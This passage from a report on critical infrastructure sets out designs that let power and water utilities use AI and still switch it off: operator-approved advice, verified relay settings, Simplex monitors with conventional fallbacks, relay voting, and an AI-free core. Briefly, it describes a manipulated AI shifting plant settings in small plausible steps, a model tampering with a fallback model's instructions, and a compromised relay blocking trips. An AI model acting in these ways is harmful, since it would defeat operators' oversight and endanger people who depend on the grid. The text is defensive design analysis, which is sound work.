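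Stress makes the problem worse. Sharma and Pursiainen note that in a crisis people's attention narrows, and they misjudge more often and cope less well with complexity. AI is also less reliable in a crisis because of distribution shift. Sharma and Pursiainen conclude that neither full automation nor a simple human override is enough, and they call for substantial investment in simulator training, exercises and operator experience. They base their argument on earlier research and did not test it in a control room.

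Staffing may matter as much as skill. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in or reverse course. If a utility needs 12 people to run its network by hand but employs only 5 because AI does the rest, training those 5 can't make up the difference. The yearly cost of keeping a manual fallback should therefore include the wages of people the utility would not otherwise need.

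## Choosing a design that combines AI with conventional control

An operator can use AI in a grid without making the grid depend on it. If a function can return to conventional control whenever someone switches its AI off, the operator gets some or most of the benefits while the AI is running, and excluding it would add little to the grid's chance of surviving an AI shutdown. How well this works depends on where the AI is placed relative to the conventional equipment.

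ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers three uses of AI. AI can work inside a safety function, as in a relay with a trained fault classifier. It can control equipment that a conventional safety function guards, such as a chemical reactor with a fixed pressure trip. Engineers can also use it to design a safety function that contains no AI itself. According to BSI, the planned requirements in TS 22440 cover the same uses.

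Shutting down a trained classifier removes part of the protection. Shutting down a learned controller leaves the protection in place, but the process stops unless another controller takes over. Shutting down a design tool has no immediate effect on relays already in service.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that some international standards explicitly forbid AI, and warns that a model that keeps learning in service gradually moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. The report concerns safety functions, so it doesn't settle what to do about forecasts or LLM assistants, or which equipment to keep free of AI. Operators have about six designs to choose from, and most operators would combine several.

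### Advice that a person approves

In the simplest design, a person makes every decision. A model forecasts the wind or suggests how to relieve an overloaded line, and an operator decides whether to act on its output. This keeps nearly all of the benefit of AI in forecasting, reserve setting and maintenance, where people have minutes or hours to decide. If the AI stops working, the operator can keep using the same controls as before.

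Human approval is far too slow for protection, and it is a burden even in much slower control tasks. Google tried this design on the cooling of its data centres from 2016. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some better practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the load across more equipment, but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later system for commercial buildings that chooses up to 12 settings every five minutes. An operator who had to approve each one would face up to 144 decisions an hour, and would probably soon approve everything or switch the tool off.

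Bad advice can also do harm slowly. Koelemij, who has worked in process automation for more than 45 years, warns in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (2026) that a manipulated AI system could change a plant's settings in small, plausible steps until little safety margin remained. The warning is about AI that acts by itself, but an AI that only advises could do the same if operators looked only at the latest step. A control room can guard against this by displaying the total change since an engineer last reviewed the settings. It can also insert wrong recommendations into simulator training to test whether operators catch them. If they catch only 6 out of 20, for example, their approval is a weak safeguard.

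### Settings and code designed in advance

Engineers can also use AI before the equipment goes into service. A model proposes relay settings or writes control code, engineers check the result, and the device then runs without any machine-learned components. Incorrect settings are a leading cause of relay misoperations, so the reliability gain could be large.

Checking a setting is often much easier than finding one. Suppose two overcurrent relays protect a line, and for any fault beyond both of them, the outer relay must trip at least 0.3 seconds before the one at the substation. The outer relay has a threshold of 400 amperes and T = 0.1. An AI tool proposes a threshold of 600 amperes and T = 0.15 for the substation relay. For a fault of 4,000 amperes, the standard curve gives

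outer relay: 0.1 × 0.14 / (10^0.02 − 1) = 0.30 seconds
substation relay: 0.15 × 0.14 / (6.67^0.02 − 1) = 0.54 seconds

The gap is about 0.25 seconds, so the proposal fails. With T = 0.2, the substation relay takes 0.72 seconds and passes. An ordinary program can repeat this check for every fault current in the study, regardless of how the AI arrived at the numbers.

Code is harder to check, but AI has made that much less work too. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Anthropic's LLM, Claude, to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. For comparison, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) cites the seL4 operating system kernel, which took 20 person-years to verify. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

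The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) average about 1.5 million lines per library, far more than anyone could read. Nobody has to read them, however. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the LLM makes things up, because a proof checker, a small program that is itself verified, rejects any invalid proof. The checker contains no AI, and a utility can run it on a computer with no outside connection.

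A proof covers only what its statement says. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope: 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, each program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A relay maker would want this guarantee, because a crashed relay protects nothing. But software that never trips would also pass, so the engineers have to add a statement of what the relay must do, such as

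if the current exceeds θ for 16 samples in a row, the trip signal follows within 2 milliseconds

This is a precise claim for a fixed threshold, and an AI system can try to prove it, but nobody has written the equivalent claim for the trained arc detector.

The main remaining risk is a wrong specification. If an engineer enters the wrong line length, the resulting θ may be wrong, and the relay will then fail even though the proof is valid. Someone other than the AI that wrote the code should therefore write the specification, or at least review it.

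With this design, a utility is almost completely independent of AI on the day the AI is shut down, but less so over the following months. Each new power line or solar farm can make the old protection settings unsuitable. If the utility can calculate new settings only with AI, its protection will gradually get worse, so it has to keep some engineers who can calculate them by conventional means.

### Learned control with a conventional guard

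Some functions require more decisions during operation than people can approve. Engineers can let AI make these decisions and add a simple monitor that switches to a conventional controller before anything dangerous happens. They call this the Simplex architecture, or run-time assurance. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes Simplex as widely adopted in control applications.

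The design makes it possible to use a controller that nobody can fully verify. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), from the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, explains that the company's engineers could not trace anything in a learned component's code to a design requirement, so they could not rule out unintended behaviour by the usual methods. A small change in conditions can also make such a component unreliable. The National Academies committee gives the example of a learned controller that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outperformed it.

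Take a water tank whose level must never exceed 400 cm. A learned controller fills it. The level can rise by 2 cm a second, the inlet valve takes 10 seconds to close, and the sensor can be wrong by 5 cm. The monitor closes the valve if

measured level + (fastest rise × closing time) + sensor error ≥ limit

It therefore switches at

400 − (2 × 10) − 5 = 375 cm

When the sensor reads 375 cm, the true level may be 380 cm. The water can rise another 20 cm while the valve closes, which brings it to 400 cm.

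This calculation doesn't depend on how the learned controller works. The tank would not overflow even if the controller had a billion parameters or an attacker had taken it over. This holds only if the controller can't alter the monitor and the numbers are right. If rust makes the valve take 20 seconds to close, the water can reach 420 cm. If the AI can open a second inlet and raise the level by 5 cm a second, the monitor has to switch at 345 cm. If the monitor reads the sensor only once a second, it has to switch 2 cm earlier. If the sensor sticks at 300 cm, the monitor never acts, so it needs its own sensor.

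Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) worked out a general version of this rule in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*. They tested it on a detailed simulation of a microgrid (a small local grid) with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the solar inverter's voltage, with a conventional droop controller as the fallback.

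They call a state recoverable if the fallback could take over there and keep the system safe from then on. To identify such states, they calculate a function h, known as a barrier certificate. It is negative in every unsafe state, and every state where it is positive is recoverable. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor predicts what h will be one step later if the network's proposed action goes ahead. It switches to the fallback if

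predicted h − largest possible prediction error ≤ 0

or if the system is so close to the edge of its modelled range that it could leave it within one step. The researchers prove that a system that starts in a recoverable state then stays safe, as long as the real equipment behaves like their model.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control, or the two controllers might alternate every few seconds. Damare and colleagues return control to the network when h is large enough to stay positive for about m more steps:

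h ≥ m × step length × |rate of change of h|

For the tank, h is the level's distance below 375 cm. With one-second steps, m = 15, and a level falling by 1 cm a second, the learned controller gets control back when the level reaches 360 cm. A mistake in this rule affects performance more than safety, because the monitor can always switch again.

To see how early the monitor acts, the researchers replaced the network with a controller that kept pushing the voltage up. The monitor intervened about three steps before the voltage would have exceeded its target by more than 3 percent. The properly trained network brought the voltage to its target without any intervention from the monitor, taking 68 to 81 milliseconds on average, depending on the configuration, compared with 102 to 116 for the droop controller.

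If the monitor keeps the system in states that the fallback can handle, officials can also switch the AI off safely at any moment. Without a monitor, a learned controller might run power lines so close to their limits that no conventional controller could take over safely, and switching the AI off would then cause a failure.

The monitor can fail too, so it should not be the last safeguard. The tank might also have an overflow pipe, which works even if the monitor and both controllers fail. Koelemij accepts AI that optimises a process within limits, but wants the AI to have no authority over protection, so that it can't change trip settings, suppress safety functions or alter the shutdown logic.

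### Google's cooling systems

Google let its AI control the cooling in its data centres directly after operators complained about the work of following the AI's recommendations. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how much energy each possible action would use. The software discards actions whose predicted effects are too uncertain or that would break the operators' limits, and sends the best remaining action to the data centre. The local control system then checks that action against its own limits before carrying it out.

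Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. One automatically returns the system to a neutral state if the AI breaks a limit. Another lets operators leave AI control at any time, and conventional rules then take over gradually to avoid sudden changes.

When direct control began, each unit of cooling took 12 percent less energy than before, and after nine months it took about 30 percent less. But this compares the AI with past performance, so other changes over the same period may account for some of the reduction. Gamble and Gao also don't report how often the system fell back to conventional rules.

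Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, made a stricter comparison at two other sites, a university cooling plant and a building with shops, homes and a clinic. A learned controller alternated daily with Trane's conventional rules for three months at each site. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and excluded the first two hours after each changeover. The learned controller saved 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at the other. Engineers had tuned the conventional rules beforehand, so the savings would probably have been larger against a typical plant's rules.

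At one site for which details are available, the learned controller stayed within its limits about as often as the conventional rules did, and both broke some limits. The learned controller saved less energy when the weather was hot and demand was high, because the equipment was running near full capacity and there were fewer choices to improve.

The evidence for efficiency is good, though it comes from the companies that built the systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the two buildings as field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The evidence on rare failures is much weaker, as it was in Yokogawa's chemical plant trial. A building also warms up over minutes or hours, so a fallback has far more time to act than it would on a collapsing grid.

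### Objections to guarded control

A monitor can limit the benefit of AI. Google deliberately kept its AI within a narrow range, and Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this reduced the savings. In the two buildings, the software had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. Luo and colleagues found that the limits on actions sometimes conflicted and left no permitted action, and they had to work out with the building managers which limits were necessary.

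However, a well-placed limit may reduce performance only slightly. The tank loses 25 cm out of 400, and the microgrid's network, even with a monitor, settled the voltage about 30 percent faster than the droop controller. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) presents provably correct switching rules that keep the advanced controller active as long as possible.

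The objection is stronger for emergencies. If a learned controller saves 10 percent of a plant's energy and the monitor overrides it 5 percent of the time, the plant still saves about 9.5 percent. But an emergency controller is useless if the monitor overrides it in every emergency. For load shedding, engineers could let the AI choose early which customers to disconnect, up to a fixed amount of load, and leave the existing relays to act if the voltage stays low. The AI could reduce the number of customers who lose power, but it couldn't stop the relays from acting.

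Another objection is that a grid has no single safe state. Staff can usually stop a chemical plant, but disconnecting part of a grid leaves people without power and, as in Spain, can push the voltage even higher. But the fallback can keep the system running instead of stopping it. In the microgrid, the droop controller goes on regulating the voltage.

Proving that a fallback can cope is much harder for a large grid. The microgrid's barrier certificate covered the voltage at one inverter, yet it needed 41 terms with only the solar panels connected and 92 with all three sources. A national grid has thousands of nodes that affect each other. Engineers can therefore use this kind of proof for individual plants, but for the whole grid they would probably have to rely on simulations, which check only selected cases.

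Fallbacks could also cause trouble if they all took over at once. Suppose 500 solar farms use the same learned voltage controller, and returning to the conventional rule changes the reactive power of each by 2 MVAr in the same direction. Switching them together would shift 1,000 MVAr almost instantly, about six times the loss near Granada that contributed to the Iberian blackout. Staggering the switch over ten minutes would limit the shift to 100 MVAr a minute. Officials may not have ten minutes in an emergency, so engineers should also simulate an immediate switch before they install the controllers.

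Finally, a fallback will decay if nobody uses it. Operators might prevent this by alternating the AI and conventional controllers, as Luo and colleagues did in the building trials, although they did so only to compare the two fairly. An operator who ran the conventional controller one day in 30 would keep about 97 percent of the savings and learn each month whether the fallback still worked. Some of those days should be hot or busy. This tests the fallback for only one function, so the operator still needs drills with all of its AI off.

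### Combining learned and conventional relays

Relays must operate within milliseconds, which is too little time for a person to approve an action or for a fallback to take over. Engineers can instead install a learned relay next to a conventional one and combine their outputs by voting.

Suppose the learned relay misses 1 percent of faults and the conventional relay misses 5 percent. If either may trip the breaker, the pair misses a fault only when both relays do. If both must agree, it misses a fault when at least one of them does. Assuming that their errors are independent:

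either may trip: 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05 percent of faults missed
both must agree: 1 − (0.99 × 0.95) = 5.95 percent of faults missed

The effect on false trips is the opposite. The table is based on the earlier network with 10,000 harmless disturbances a year and assumed false-trip rates of 0.1 percent for the learned relay and 0.02 percent for the conventional relay. It also includes a scheme with a second conventional relay, which has the same error rates as the first but works on a different principle.

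| Rule | Faults missed | False trips a year | If the learned relay is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either may trip | 0.05 percent | 12 | The conventional relay works alone: 5 percent missed, 2 false trips |
| Both must agree | 5.95 percent | 0.002 | Nothing trips, unless the scheme then lets the conventional relay act alone |
| Two out of three must agree | 0.35 percent | 0.004 | Two conventional relays remain: 0.25 percent missed if either may trip, 9.75 percent if both must agree |

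Real relays will do worse than this because some faults, such as weak faults through dry soil, are hard for both relays to detect. If the conventional relay also misses every fault that the learned relay misses, the either-may-trip rule misses 1 percent of faults, 20 times as many as in the table. An engineer can measure the overlap by running the same recorded faults through both relays.

The right rule depends on whether a missed fault or a needless trip does more harm. Letting either relay trip may suit a rural line through dry grass. Requiring both to agree is safer on a major transmission line, but only if other relays will clear the faults that the pair misses. Voting among three relays reduces both kinds of error but costs more. The commercial arc detector also combines three results, but it weighs them instead of counting votes.

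The rule also determines what a faulty or compromised model could do. If either relay may trip, the model can disconnect a healthy line but can't stop the conventional relay from acting. Requiring both to agree keeps the model from disconnecting anything by itself but lets it block every trip. Protection that must work regardless of AI therefore can't give a learned relay a veto. A ban on AI in protection would forbid all three schemes.

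### Falling back to a weaker model

Some AI tools, such as the Californian grid operator's outage agents, do more work than the available staff could take over. A proposal called safe fallback is meant for such cases. If a model turned out to be dangerous, the provider would shut it down and send its customers' requests to an older, weaker model that people have more reason to trust. The provider and its customers would plan and test the switch in advance, including any new instructions the older model needs. The proposal is only a sketch and doesn't specify which model or system should take over in each case.

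A safe, older model to fall back on would keep much of the benefit when one model fails, and it could make officials more willing to shut the failing model down. But it does not provide a shutdown path that is independent of AI. The older model may run in the same data centre, depend on the same login service and have flaws from the same training data. If a power failure or a government order disables all the provider's models, the fallback is lost too. A capable model with access to the older one's instructions could also have tampered with them.

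A small frozen model on the utility's own computers is more independent. If a cloud forecasting service became unavailable, the utility could switch to the local model, and then to an updated lookup table if that failed too. It would have to test the table separately, because a successful drill with the local model doesn't show that the table works.

### Keeping AI out of essential equipment only

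A utility can also use AI in most of its operations but exclude it from a small core of equipment needed to disconnect AI systems and supply essential customers. For an electricity company, the core might include the breakers that feed large data centres, ordinary line protection, the governors and voltage regulators at some power plants, and the plants that can start without outside power. It would also include the radios that crews need to coordinate a restart. A water company might choose the pumps, valves and treatment equipment that supply hospitals.

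The break-even rule shows why a small core can be good value. The earlier example, with C = £30 million, L = £10 billion and Δq = 0.5, gave a threshold of 0.6 percent a year. Suppose that excluding AI from the core costs only £6 million and protects £7 billion of the £10 billion, because a blackout does most of its harm when it reaches hospitals, water and communications:

core: p > 6 million / (0.5 × 7 billion) = 0.17 percent a year
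everything else: p > 24 million / (0.5 × 3 billion) = 1.6 percent a year

With these invented figures, someone who puts the chance at 0.5 percent a year should exclude AI only from the core. A single calculation for the whole grid would have led them not to exclude it anywhere.

The core is harder to separate on a power grid than in most industries, because everything connected to a grid shares one frequency. If AI-controlled power plants outside the core fail, the frequency drops inside it too. The utility therefore needs conventional relays that can disconnect the core from the rest of the grid, and enough generation inside the core to meet its demand. If the core has 500 MW of demand and its plants are producing 450 MW when it separates, governors have to add 50 MW within seconds, or relays will disconnect some of the essential customers.

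A utility can also become dependent on AI again without noticing, for example when a supplier adds AI to a controller in a software update. The utility has to keep checking its inventory, and it should test whether the core still works when separated from everything else.

### Matching designs to functions

The choice depends mostly on how quickly a function must act, whether a conventional substitute exists, and how serious a mistake would be. The table lists a suggested design for each main function, for an operator who wants to use AI where it helps and still be able to switch it off.

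| Function | Design | Gain kept | After an AI shutdown | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and reserve setting | AI advises; staff keep a conventional method up to date | Nearly all | Staff use the conventional method and buy more reserve | The conventional method is out of date |
| Relay settings and control code | AI designs them; engineers verify and freeze them | Most | Relays keep working, but new settings take longer | The specification or grid data are wrong |
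| Protection of major transmission lines | Conventional relays trip; AI only alerts operators | Warnings of relay errors | Protection is unchanged | Conventional relays keep their present weaknesses |
| Detection of fallen wires where fire risk is high | A learned or a conventional relay may trip | Faster disconnection, if field trials confirm it | The conventional relay remains but misses more fallen wires | False trips |
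| Voltage control at a solar farm; cooling; distillation | Learned controller with a monitor and a conventional fallback | Most of the gain in efficiency | The conventional controller takes over | A shared sensor fails, or many sites switch at once |
| Emergency load shedding | AI acts early within a fixed limit; conventional relays act if it fails | Some of the reduction in customers disconnected | Conventional relays act alone | An emergency unlike the simulations |
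| Outage planning and alarm assistance | AI advises, with a weaker model and then manual work as fallbacks | Nearly all | Staff do the most urgent work by hand | Too few trained staff |
| Disconnecting data centres, restarting the grid and supplying essential customers | No AI | None, but the loss is small if the core is small | The core keeps working | A hidden dependence on AI outside the core |
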